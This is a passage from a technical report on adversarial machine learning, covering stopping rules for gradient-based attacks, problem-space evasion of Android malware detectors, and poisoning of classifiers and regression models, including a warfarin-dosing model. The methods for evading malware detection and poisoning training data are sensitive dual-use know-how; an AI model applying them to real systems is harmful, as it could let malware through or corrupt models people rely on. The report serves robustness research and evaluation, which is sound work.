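This is a case of the exact projection for an ℓ1 ball and a box, and Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. For a = (1.4, 0.9, 0.5, −0.2) and a budget of 2, the search begins with the interval from −1.2 to 1.4:

| μ | Clipped entries | Total | Next move |
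|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0) | 2.2 | raise μ |
| 0.75 | (0.65, 0.15, 0, 0) | 0.8 | lower μ |
| 0.425 | (0.975, 0.475, 0.075, 0) | 1.525 | lower μ |
| 0.2, after more halvings | (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0) | 2 | stop |

Finding μ to within a millionth takes 22 halvings.

The result still contains fractions, but a link can't be partly added. Xu and colleagues treat each entry as the probability of flipping that link. They draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most harmful one that meets the budget. In the earlier example with three features at ⅓, each draw has a 44 percent chance of changing exactly one feature, so 20 draws almost certainly include a valid attack that rounding would miss. Each draw in that example also has a 26 percent chance of exceeding the budget.

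They tested the attack on two standard graphs, Cora and Citeseer, with 200 iterations and a budget equal to 5 percent of the existing links. On Cora, the attack raised the error rate on 1,000 test nodes from 18.2 to 28.0 percent, while a greedy attack raised it to 25.2 percent. On Citeseer, the attack raised it from 28.9 to 36.0 percent, and the greedy attack raised it to 34.6 percent. Passing through impossible points can therefore make an attack more effective if it has a good way to get back to possible ones.

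The budget is hard to choose. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a small budget may fail to change a node's label, while a large one makes the attack easier to notice.

### From a feature vector to a working object

A feature vector can satisfy every known rule and still match no real file or program. Software detectors turn a program into features, but there is usually no way to turn features back into a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four requirements for a real attack: the attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive processing such as the removal of unused code.

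Making one change often forces others. For example, adding a function call to an app may also require parameters and supporting code, which alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and compare their effect to a projection, because building a working object shifts the ideal vector found by the ascent to one the attacker can achieve. The attacker usually can't calculate this shift in advance. It can help or hurt the attack, and a high-confidence attack is more likely to still work after the shift than one that has only just crossed the decision boundary.

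Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if some feature vector within the constraints fools the model. Testers could misuse this result by mistaking a failed gradient search for proof that no such vector exists, or by setting stricter constraints than a real attacker faces. A distance limit chosen for convenience may well be too strict.

Their own experiment shows that distance, measured by counting changed features, can overstate a detector's protection. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, they trained two linear malware detectors, one of them hardened so that an attacker would have to change more features. They then added code from harmless apps to malicious ones, accounting for the side effects of each piece. Every malicious app that their software could process evaded both detectors, usually after less than 100 seconds of code modification. The hardened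 detector forced them to add more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary one. The success rate leaves out apps on which the code-editing tool failed, and the practical check confirmed only that the altered apps installed and started.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested modifying the real object at every iteration and continuing from the resulting features. Each new gradient would then reflect the side effects of earlier changes. But at 100 seconds per modification, 100 iterations would take almost three hours for a single app.

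## When should the search stop, and how many iterations does it take?

The loop used by Demontis and colleagues ends once an iteration barely changes A, whereas most PGD attacks run for a number of iterations fixed in advance. Neither rule checks whether the point has reached a maximum. These are the usual choices:

| Stop when | What this detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A changes by at most τ | slow progress | very short steps also make progress slow |
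| The point barely moves | a short last step | the step may have been short for other reasons |
| The gradient is close to zero | a flat objective | the gradient is often large at a maximum on the edge |
| A projected gradient step of fixed η barely moves the point | no allowed uphill move | any flat region passes |
| The model misclassifies the point | success | a failed run never meets it |
| The count reaches a fixed number | nothing about the point | A may still be rising |

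The stopping rules can give different results on the same run. In the earlier ℓ∞ example, sign steps of 0.4 eventually alternate between two points where A is −2.33, so a test on the change in A ends the run at the fifth iteration, short of the best allowed value. Tests on movement or gradient length would never end it, because the point keeps moving by 0.4 and the gradient has length 3.10 at both points. A projected gradient step with η = 1 would move the point by 0.7 or 0.8, which correctly shows that the attack can still improve.

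### Why the gradient can be large at a maximum

The gradient doesn't have to be zero at a maximum on the edge of the feasible set, because it can point straight out of the set, as it does at the best point of the radius-1 example.

A better test measures how much A could still rise, to first order, if the attacker moved to another allowed point. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, define this quantity for a point x with gradient g:

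c(x) = max g·(z − x), over all z ∈ Φ

The first-order stationary condition is adapted from a 1956 method for constrained optimisation. Its value is never negative, because choosing z = x gives zero. If Φ is convex, the value is zero exactly when x is a stationary point.

For an ℓ∞ ball, c has a simple formula. Let x₀ be the original input and d = x − x₀ the current change. Any allowed point is z = x₀ + u, where every entry of u lies between −ε and ε, so

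g·(z − x) = g·u − g·d

Only g·u depends on the choice of z. As for the steepest ℓ∞ step, its largest value is ε‖g‖₁, which gives

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − g·d

The same sum can be written feature by feature, as |gᵢ| times the distance feature i can still move uphill before it reaches its limit. No term is negative, so c is zero only if every feature either has a zero gradient entry or is already at its uphill limit.

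Wang and colleagues list two ways for c to reach zero, which are that the whole gradient vanishes or that every feature is at its uphill limit. With more than one feature, c is also zero in a mixed case, where some features are at their uphill limits and the gradient is zero for the rest. This happens at (1.5, 1), the best point in the ℓ∞ example, where the gradient is (3, 0) and the first feature is at its limit. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses the same two cases in a proof about inputs with a single feature, where the mixed case can't occur.

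The formula also leaves out the range of valid pixel values. If a pixel is already at 1 and its gradient entry is positive, the formula may still include room for the pixel to increase, which keeps c above zero even at the best allowed point. This can be fixed by measuring each pixel's room in the direction of its gradient to either the perturbation bound or the end of the valid range, whichever is nearer.

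If A is dome-shaped, c is also an upper limit on the remaining gain, because a dome never rises above its tangent. For an ℓ2 ball the formula becomes ε‖g‖₂ − g·d. In the radius-1 example it gives these values:

| Point | Length of gradient | c | Gain still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7.21 | 7.21 | 5.96 |
| (0.832, 0.555) | 4.69 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| (0.889, 0.457) | 4.75 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is slightly longer at the best point than at the point before it, while c falls to zero. For a neural network's loss, however, c doesn't guarantee how much gain remains, and it is also zero at the bottom of a valley, where the gradient vanishes.

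Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They ran ten-step PGD on the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by c, from 0 to 0.1. Across the groups, average loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as c decreased. In 20 individual runs, c fell towards zero while the loss levelled off at very different values, so a loss of 2 could be the end of one run and the middle of another.

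They then used c to decide when to stop each attack in adversarial training. The attack on a training image ends once c falls below a threshold, which starts high and shrinks to zero late in training. They chose this schedule because well-converged attacks helped late in training but seemed to do harm early on. Their printed pseudocode appears to reverse the test, so it would keep updating images that had already converged, but the comment beside it describes the intended rule.

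### Stopping far from a maximum

If the step is very short, the change in A can fall below the tolerance anywhere on a slope. For example, if A rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, a step of 0.0001 changes A by 0.00005. Biggio's solver for SecML has a default tolerance of 0.0001, so it would stop at the first iteration. If the slope continued for a distance of 1, the attacker would miss a gain of 0.5. A movement test with the same tolerance would also stop there, but c would be 0.5 if the attacker had a distance of 1 left to move.

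A line search usually prevents this because it tries a longer step when the first trial step is short. This works less well near the curved edge of an ℓ2 ball, where Biggio's solver can move at most 0.001 per iteration with its default grid. The solver stops there whenever the slope along the edge is below 0.1. In the radius-1 example, it stops about 0.012 before the best point, with A within 0.0006 of its best value. On a long, gentle slope, the gap in A could be much larger.

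Like the raw step size, the tolerance depends on the scale of the objective. Multiplying A by ten makes a tolerance of 0.0001 ten times stricter.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, avoid the problem of scale with a relative test. They track the best loss found so far and calculate what share of the run's total improvement came in the last ten iterations. If the share is at least 1 percent, they treat the attack as unfinished. In a run of 100 equal steps up a constant slope, the last ten contribute 10 percent, so the test flags the run however short the steps are. The test also flags any ten-iteration run that makes progress, because the last ten iterations are the whole run.

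In flat regions, this test and all the others based on A or its gradient can wrongly indicate convergence. Pintor and colleagues rebuilt defensive distillation, a defence that gives a network almost no gradient around its training points. The attack couldn't change the loss at all, so the run looked perfectly converged, and the network still classified 95 percent of 100 MNIST digits correctly. When they computed the loss from the network's scores before their conversion to probabilities, accuracy under attack fell to 1 percent. They therefore check separately for zero gradients. Biggio's code instead returns the old point if the gradient is shorter than 10⁻²⁰, so the change in A is zero and the run ends as if it had converged.

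The same effect probably explains why the 2013 attack on PDF detectors stalled against many neural networks. Those networks passed their final score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value g between 0 and 1. The gradient therefore contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about one millionth when g is 0.999999. The attack normalised the gradient to keep its steps at full length, but a full step could still leave the output almost unchanged. Biggio and colleagues found that the attack evaded the neural networks far more often when they added a term to the objective that favours files resembling known harmless ones, because this gave the search a direction to follow.

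### A signed test and an absolute one

The stopping test printed in the 2013 paper has the sign problem described earlier, so it would end a run after a step that lowers F from 2.0 to 1.5, a difference of −0.5. But the paper shows a digit after 500 iterations, so the experiments presumably used a different test.

Demontis and colleagues use the absolute difference, as does Biggio's code. The same step then counts as a change of 0.5, so the run continues. An absolute test also lets the run continue after a step that makes A much worse. With fixed steps this can be useful, because the attack may recover from an overshoot, but the last point may not be the best one.

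SecML's bisection search never accepts such a step. But if the search finds no improvement, A doesn't change and the loop ends, even if a finer grid would have found one.

### Detecting cycles

PGD with a fixed sign step often doesn't settle at one point. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use this to end failed runs early. Each new point depends only on the current one, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same sequence forever. If none of those points fooled the model, more iterations can't help. Their method stores a hash of each perturbation and stops when one recurs.

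This argument requires a deterministic model, a constant step size and no momentum, because momentum makes the next step depend on earlier gradients. A cycle means that this run has failed, but a restart from a different point could still succeed.

Doldo and colleagues tested 12 networks trained to resist attacks, with a step of ε/4 and a cap of 1,000 iterations. The final accuracies were identical with and without cycle detection. The table shows six of the networks; the saving is the reduction in total iterations:

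| Network | Images | Median iterations when the attack succeeds | Mean iterations when it fails | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 3 | 91 | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 3 | 583 | 41.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 3 | 37 | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 983 | 1.7% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 542 | 45.8% |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 35 | 96.4% |

The totals without cycle detection already assume that the attack stops at its first success, so the savings come entirely from failed runs. The savings vary widely because on some networks the attack enters a cycle within a few dozen iterations, while on others most failed runs reach the iteration cap first. Nothing in the results explains this difference, so a tester can't predict the saving for a new network.

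In one run on the Carmon2019 network, the attack began alternating between two points after 845 iterations; in another, it began a cycle of four points after 934. Doldo and colleagues also plotted the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors in a two-point cycle on this network, which settled near 0.7. For vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, that means about 15 percent of the signs flipped at every step and the rest stayed the same. As in the two-feature example, most features were held at a limit while a few moved back and forth.

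### Typical iteration counts

Demontis and colleagues cap their attack at 1,000 iterations and report that it typically converges after about a hundred. SecML has the same default cap, but it counts the starting point and so allows 999 updates. These counts aren't directly comparable with those of fixed-step attacks, because each iteration of these two attacks includes a line search.

For fixed steps, the total distance covered matters as much as the number of steps. Wang and colleagues point out that 12 steps of ε/6 are enough to reach the surface of an ℓ∞ ball from any starting point inside it, if the gradient keeps its direction. Twelve such steps add up to 2ε, the width of the ball. Networks they trained with between 10 and 40 steps of this size had very similar robustness.

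The counts in use vary a great deal. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) describes about 40 steps of 2/255 as the usual benchmark for ℓ∞ attacks. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, use 250 steps under an ℓ2 limit, while Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 under an ℓ∞ limit. The last column below divides the combined length of all steps by ε:

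| Attack | Iterations | Step | ε | Combined length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, digit example | 500 | 10 grey levels in total | 5,000 grey levels in total | 1ε |
| Durgule | 20 | ε/4 | 0.1 or 0.2 | 5ε |
| Zou and colleagues | 250 | 0.3 | 7 | 10.7ε |
| Pintor and colleagues, standard run | 100 | 0.03 | 8/255 | 96ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | up to 1,000 | ε/4 | 4/255 or 8/255 | up to 250ε |

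The digit example took 500 iterations because each one changed the image by 10 grey levels, summed over all pixels, and the attacker was allowed a total change of 5,000. The number of iterations is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the search would converge. The target was also a linear classifier, whose gradient never changes direction.

An attack with too few steps can make a weak defence look strong. Pintor and colleagues repeated the original test of one defence, an ensemble of networks, using ten steps of 0.003 and ε = 0.031. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 0.030, so an attack starting from the original image couldn't reach the limit of 0.031. The ensemble classified 48 percent of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly under this attack, but none when the attack took 100 steps.

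### A minimum number of steps

Zou and colleagues prove a limit on how fast an ℓ2 attack can raise its objective when it normalises the gradient and takes steps of length α. The proof assumes that A is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance within the permitted region.

For a smooth objective, a move s from a point with gradient g raises A by at most g·s + L‖s‖²/2. Projection never lengthens a step, so s has length α at most, and g·s is at most α‖g‖₂. Adding up these limits over n iterations gives

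A(xₙ) − A(x₀) ≤ α(‖g₀‖₂ + … + ‖gₙ₋₁‖₂) + nLα²/2

Suppose the attack has to raise A by Δ and the gradient is never longer than G along the way. Rearranging gives a minimum number of iterations:

n ≥ Δ / (αG + Lα²/2)

Smaller gradients or shorter steps require more iterations. Zou and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, one trained in the ordinary way and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct guesses. During attacks with α = 0.3, the gradient's length was about 0.6 on the ordinary network and 0.1 on the network trained by reinforcement learning.

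Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. A network can't misclassify an image while it gives the true class a probability above one half, so the loss must reach at least 0.69. If the loss starts at 0.01, the bound implies that the attack needs at least 4 iterations on the ordinary network and at least 10 on the other.

We can use the bound to show that a run was too short, but not that it was long enough. With the same assumed L, 250 iterations could raise the loss by up to 18.75 on the second network, far more than misclassification requires. Yet that network still classified 55.8 percent of images correctly after 250 iterations, compared with 5.0 percent for the ordinary network.

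Changes of direction probably explain much of this. On the second network, successive gradients were often unrelated or opposed, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If all steps point the same way, 24 steps of 0.3 are enough to reach the edge of a ball of radius 7. If every step is at right angles to all the others, distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so 250 steps end 4.7 from the start and reaching the edge takes 545.

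Small gradients and long runs were thus misleading evidence of robustness. When Zou and colleagues ran the attack on the ordinary network and tested the other network on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 8.3 percent. The direct search had missed most of the images that could fool that network.

### Does the loss level off within 20 steps?

Durgule recorded the loss at every step of 20-step attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The attacks targeted three versions of a small network, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each version, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images, using one random starting point per image.

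The average loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which Durgule takes as evidence that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence. This is reasonable for the average, but it can level off while some runs are still improving or many are bouncing between points. Each step was ε/4 long, so eight were enough to cross the ball. The results of Doldo and colleagues also suggest that most successful attacks need only a few iterations, although some images took far longer.

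Durgule's comparison of two adversarially trained networks also shows that a loss curve at one perturbation limit is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one. At ε = 0.1, the networks' final average losses were 0.388 and 0.440. At ε = 0.2, their accuracies under attack were 8.35 and 68.24 percent. Durgule argues from these figures that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But at ε = 0.1, where the loss curves were recorded, the accuracies were also similar, at 72.98 and 75.26 percent.

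In the study, the networks differed more clearly in the step at which an attack first succeeded. The attack usually fooled the network with ordinary training at the first step, but on the network trained with ε = 0.2 it failed on many images even after all 20 steps.

### Stopping at the first success or continuing

A tester who only wants to know how many images an attack succeeds on can save a great deal of computation by stopping each run at its first success. On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Doldo and colleagues found that the median attack succeeded after three steps of ε/4, when no pixel could have changed by more than three quarters of the limit ε. They report that three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, don't check for success during the run and so perform every iteration.

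Stopping as soon as the attack succeeds produces a weaker adversarial example. In the linear example from the beginning, sign steps of 0.1 first succeed at the sixth step, where the score is −0.3. Four more steps lower the score to −1.5, which makes the attack more likely to transfer from a surrogate to the target model.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues demonstrated an attack that makes a classifier read a 3 as a 7. The classifier already misreads an early image, but the attack continues to the 500th iteration, where the image still looks only slightly like a 7. When the objective also favours resemblance to real sevens, the classifier's score falls more slowly, but the final image looks like a mixture of the two digits.

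Continuing after a success is also risky, because a later step can undo it even if every step raises the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model misclassifies an image, giving the true class a probability of 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, for a loss of 0.80. If the attack then lowers the true class to 0.30 but spreads the rest over three classes at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the loss rises to 1.20, yet the model classifies the image correctly again. An objective that subtracts the true class's score from the highest wrong score avoids this, because it is positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

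Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. They repeated the original test of a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer. For 23 percent of the images, the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that did not fool the model. The published method gave an accuracy of 67 percent, and counting these images as successes would have lowered it to about 44 percent with no extra iterations. They propose letting the attack continue after it succeeds, but storing the best successful point it has found.

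## What changes when the attack point is training data?

In a poisoning attack, every move of the attack point changes the training data, so the learner ends up with a different model. This is the bilevel problem from the start of the report: the attacker chooses x′ to maximise the validation loss L, while the learner chooses its parameters w⋆ to minimise the training objective 𝓛 on D_tr ∪ {(x′, y)}, the training data plus the attack point. A tiny regression problem shows how the two levels interact. The model predicts w·x from one feature x, and the only clean training point has feature 1 and response 1, so training gives w = 1. The attacker adds a point with feature x′ and a fixed response of −1. The learner then minimises

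𝓛 = ½(w − 1)² + ½(wx′ + 1)²

The attacker measures the loss on a clean validation point, again with feature 1 and response 1, so L = ½(w − 1)². If x′ = 1, the two training points' effects on w cancel, so w⋆ is 0 and L is 0.5.

Since x′ doesn't appear in L, an attacker who differentiated L with the model held fixed would get a gradient of zero. But moving the point to x′ = 1.1 changes the trained w to −0.045, which raises L to 0.546.

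### The hypergradient

To find the true gradient, the attacker can use a condition that holds whenever training has reached a minimum, which is that the training gradient is zero:

∇_w𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x′, y)}, w⋆) = 0

This has to remain true as the attack point moves, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to x′ is also zero:

∇ₓ∇_w𝓛 + (∂w⋆/∂x′)ᵀ ∇²_w𝓛 = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the move on the training gradient. The second is the effect of the parameters' response, which has to cancel it. Solving for ∂w⋆/∂x′ and applying the chain rule to L gives the hypergradient, in the form that Demontis and colleagues use:

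∇ₓA = ∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇_w𝓛)(∇²_w𝓛)⁻¹∇_wL

Its four parts are:

- ∇ₓL is the effect of the attack point on the validation loss if the parameters stay fixed. It is zero for a linear model. It can be nonzero for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which compares each input with stored training points.
- ∇ₓ∇_w𝓛 has a row for each feature and a column for each parameter. Its entries show how the training gradient changes as the attack point moves.
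- ∇²_w𝓛, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training objective. The more sharply the objective curves, the less the parameters shift.
- ∇_wL shows how the validation loss changes with each parameter.

In the example at x′ = 1, these are 0, 1, 2 and −1, so the hypergradient is 0 − 1 × ½ × (−1) = 0.5. The predicted rise in L from increasing x′ by 0.1 is therefore 0.05, and the actual rise is 0.046.

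A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio et al., 2017) describes a method that takes less computation. The attacker first solves (∇²_w𝓛)v = ∇_wL for v by conjugate gradient, an iterative method, and then multiplies v by ∇ₓ∇_w𝓛. Conjugate gradient uses only the Hessian's product with one vector at a time, so the attacker never has to compute the whole matrix. Two gradients, computed at slightly different parameters, give a good estimate of each product.

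### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes training ends exactly at a minimum, and that this minimum shifts smoothly as the attack point moves. If an unregularised linear model has two identical features, the training objective depends only on the sum of their weights, so the Hessian has no inverse and ∂w⋆/∂x′ has no unique value. Neural networks also have many equally good parameter settings, and their training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. Even for a convex model, Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that loose training tolerances can make the hypergradient inaccurate.

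Support vector machines pose a different problem because their solution changes smoothly only while every training point stays in its group: exactly on the margin around the decision boundary, violating the margin, or safely beyond it. Points safely beyond the margin have no influence on the model, so if the attack point moves there, the hypergradient becomes zero and the attack stops. Biggio and colleagues warned in 2012 that this could happen if the attack started too close to the edge of the class whose label the point carries.

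LASSO, a linear method that penalises the absolute size of each weight, sets many weights to exactly zero, where the penalty has no derivative. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) replace the missing derivative with the value implied by the zero-gradient condition, and assume that the condition still holds as the attack point moves.

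### Differentiating through a training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the zero-gradient condition by differentiating a training run that stops after T steps. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate ρ computes w_{t+1} = w_t − ρ∇_w𝓛(w_t), which depends smoothly on x′, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. The method works backwards from the last step:

1. Train for T steps. Set d_w to ∇_wL at the final parameters, and d_x to zero.
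2. Subtract ρ(∇ₓ∇_w𝓛)d_w from d_x.
3. Subtract ρ(∇²_w𝓛)d_w from d_w.
4. Undo one training step to recover the earlier parameters. Repeat from line 2 until all T steps are undone.
5. Return ∇ₓL + d_x as the hypergradient.

In the example with x′ = 1, suppose training starts at w = 0 with ρ = 0.1. The parameter is already at its best value and never moves, but the estimated hypergradient still depends on the number of steps. It is 0.336 after 5 steps, 0.446 after 10 and 0.494 after 20, while the exact value is 0.5. A short run underestimates it because it leaves out part of the parameter's response. With many parameters, truncation can also change the hypergradient's direction, because the response builds up more slowly in directions where the training objective curves gently.

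Undoing the steps saves the memory needed to store every intermediate set of parameters. For plain gradient descent, however, the published procedure undoes them only approximately, because it adds back the gradient at the later parameters instead of the earlier ones. If training in the example started at w = 1, each step would shrink w to 80 percent of its previous value, and undoing the step would bring w back to only 96 percent of its value before the step. In experiments on spam and malware detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a small neural network and 80 or 100 for linear models.

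### Training a model for every trial step

Since every evaluation in a line search needs a newly trained model, bisection capped at 20 trials, with a slope check at each, can take about 40 training runs per outer iteration. A hundred outer iterations would take about 4,000 runs for a single attack point, compared with about 100 for a fixed step. The slope check also requires very accurate training because it compares A at two points that are extremely close together. If training stops early, the difference may come mostly from training error.

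Biggio and colleagues had a more specific reason to reject a line search in 2012. Their attack stored the support vector machine's solution for the clean data and updated it incrementally for the current attack point, rather than retraining from scratch. Such an update is quick for a small move, but a long trial step may push many training points from one group to another and take far more work. The gradient formula also holds only while the groups stay the same, and the longest step that preserves them is hard to find, so a small fixed step was safer.

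If the learner retrains fully each time, a long trial step takes about as much computation as a short one. A line search can then save time by reducing the number of iterations, which is why Muñoz-González and colleagues used one in their attack on a convolutional network. Later attacks also made each training run shorter. Xiao and colleagues, who attacked linear models with convex objectives and only 300 clean training points, suggested starting each run from the previous solution (a warm start). Storing trained models also avoids retraining, since the next gradient uses the model from the accepted trial step.

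Xiao and colleagues also chose backtracking, which can accept the first trial step after a single training run. Their search follows the straight line from the current point to the projection of one gradient step. The printed condition accepts a step only if the attacker's objective falls by a sufficient amount, but the attack is meant to raise that objective, so the condition is presumably a slip carried over from minimisation.

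### Moving several points

With q attack points, the gradient ascent has q times as many variables. Xiao and colleagues handle this by updating one point at a time:

1. Train on the clean data and all the current attack points.
2. Compute the hypergradient for one attack point and move it, using backtracking to choose the step.
3. Repeat lines 1 and 2 for each of the other attack points.
4. Stop if the whole pass changed the objective by less than a tolerance. Otherwise, start another pass.

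This procedure has two nested stopping tests. The inner test ends a line search once a step improves the objective enough, and the outer test ends the attack once a full pass barely improves it. A point that can't be improved in one pass may be improvable in the next, because the other points have moved. A greedy attack can't make these later improvements, because it adds points one at a time and never changes them afterwards. However, a pass over 75 points takes at least 75 training runs.

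For their convolutional network, Muñoz-González and colleagues instead ran the ascent on one point before moving to the next, and made two passes over the whole set. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, updated different points on different processor cores to save time. Simultaneous updates presumably can't be adjusted for one another until the next pass, so their combined effect may be smaller than the separate line searches predict.

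### Why the attack point needs a box

An adversarial example has to stay close to its original, but a poisoning point may not need to resemble any existing input. The poisoning point still needs limits, because the harm can otherwise grow indefinitely. In the regression example, suppose the attacker keeps x′ = 1 and changes the response y instead. Training then gives w = (1 + y)/2, and the validation loss is (y − 1)²/8. The loss rises from 0.5 at y = −1 to 15.1 at y = −10 and keeps growing as y decreases, so an unrestricted attack would never converge.

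In a two-dimensional test with a linear support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues limited each feature to between −4 and 4, and the attack ended in a corner of that square. With a nonlinear kernel whose influence fades with distance, the attack found a local maximum. For PDF files, Xiao and colleagues limited each keyword count to 20, because an attacker could otherwise influence training arbitrarily by adding keywords. The permitted region may also depend on the label. If a person or an antivirus program labels the data, the altered point must still receive the label the attacker wants.

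### Poisoning digit and malware classifiers

In the 2012 digit study, Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. The attacker measured the validation loss on 500 separate images. The attack copied an image of one digit and gave it the other digit's label. Gradient ascent then changed the pixels until the test error reached 15 to 20 percent.

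The error at the first iteration, which was due to the wrong label alone, was much lower than the final error. The optimised images began to resemble the digit named by their label. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened to look more like a 1. Over repeated runs, the average error rose steadily as attack points were added, but results varied widely between random training sets. Each training set had only 100 images, so a single point had far more influence than it would in a large dataset.

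Xiao and colleagues tested attacks with more points on malware detection in PDF files. Each training set had 300 files described by 114 keyword counts, and the attacker added up to 75 points, or 20 percent of the resulting data. LASSO's average error over five runs rose from 2 to 20 percent. Two other linear methods, ridge regression and the elastic net, did slightly better under attack. Copying random files and flipping their labels did much less damage. An attacker who had only similar training data did almost as well as one with the real data.

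The attack also changed which keywords the models relied on most. Xiao and colleagues compared the top keywords before and after poisoning using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight keywords for the top 30 of 114. The index for LASSO fell close to zero with less than 5 percent poisoning. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but the result shows only that the attacker can disrupt it, not that the attacker can make the model select particular features.

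Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. They attacked a linear model trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits, and fewer than 60 added points almost doubled its error rate. They then changed the objective so that the model would read 8s as 3s. This only required changing the validation data to contain 8s labelled as 3s and minimising the loss on them. With less than 4 percent of the training data poisoned, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20 to 50 percent, while the other digits were largely unaffected.

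### Poisoning regression

A regression model predicts a number, so an attacker can change the response of a poisoning point as well as its features. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on data about drug doses, loans and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and scaled all features and responses to between 0 and 1. The attack points were copies of training records with the original response y replaced by either 1 − y or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1.

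For LASSO on house prices, they reported these mean squared errors:

| Starting response | What the attack moves | Data used for the objective | 12% poisoning | 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | features | training | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded | features | training | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | training | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded | features and response | training | 0.080 | 0.172 |
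| 1 − y | features and response | validation | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The first row shows an adaptation of the attack by Xiao and colleagues. The last attack produced an error almost seven times as high at 20 percent poisoning. The poisoned model did worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to moving the response. In this table, however, moving it made almost no difference when the objective used training data. The large gain appeared only when they also switched to validation data. They don't list an attack that used validation data but moved only the features, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The starting response clearly mattered, since rounding it more than tripled the error at 20 percent poisoning with the ascent unchanged.

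The dose data are used to predict how much warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, a patient needs each week. With 20 percent poisoning, the attack on LASSO changed the predicted dose by at least 93 percent for three quarters of patients and by at least 359 percent for a tenth. Jagielski and colleagues call some of these figures averages, but the figures come from a table of quantiles, so each is the minimum change for its group.

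A much simpler attack usually did less damage than gradient ascent, but sometimes did more. It drew random points from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, pushed their features to the limits and set their responses to extreme values. On house prices, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for gradient ascent against ridge regression and 408 against LASSO. The simple attack's error was 11 percent higher than gradient ascent's for LASSO on the loan data and 40 percent higher for ridge regression on PDF files. In those two cases, gradient ascent had clearly stopped well below the worst case.

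### Poisoning that makes data removal slow

A poisoning attack can also slow down data removal while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, as Marchant and colleagues' attack on machine unlearning does. The system normally removes data by making a quick, approximate correction to a linear classifier's parameters. Each correction adds to an upper bound on the accumulated error, and once that bound passes a threshold, the system has to retrain from scratch. The attacker adds training points whose removal requires an unusually large correction.

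The table gives the average number of removal requests that the system handled before its first full retraining:

| Data | Ordinary points | Poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, only 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 |
| Movement data from phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 |

In every case the poisoned points made up less than 1 percent of the training data, and they changed the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

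The attack takes ten steps and chooses the size of each by backtracking, shrinking it until the step achieves at least half of the predicted improvement. It tests each step before projecting the result, so the projected image may not keep that improvement. For an MNIST image, the first trial step has length 78.4, but two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart. The search therefore often tests steps on images with pixel values outside that range.

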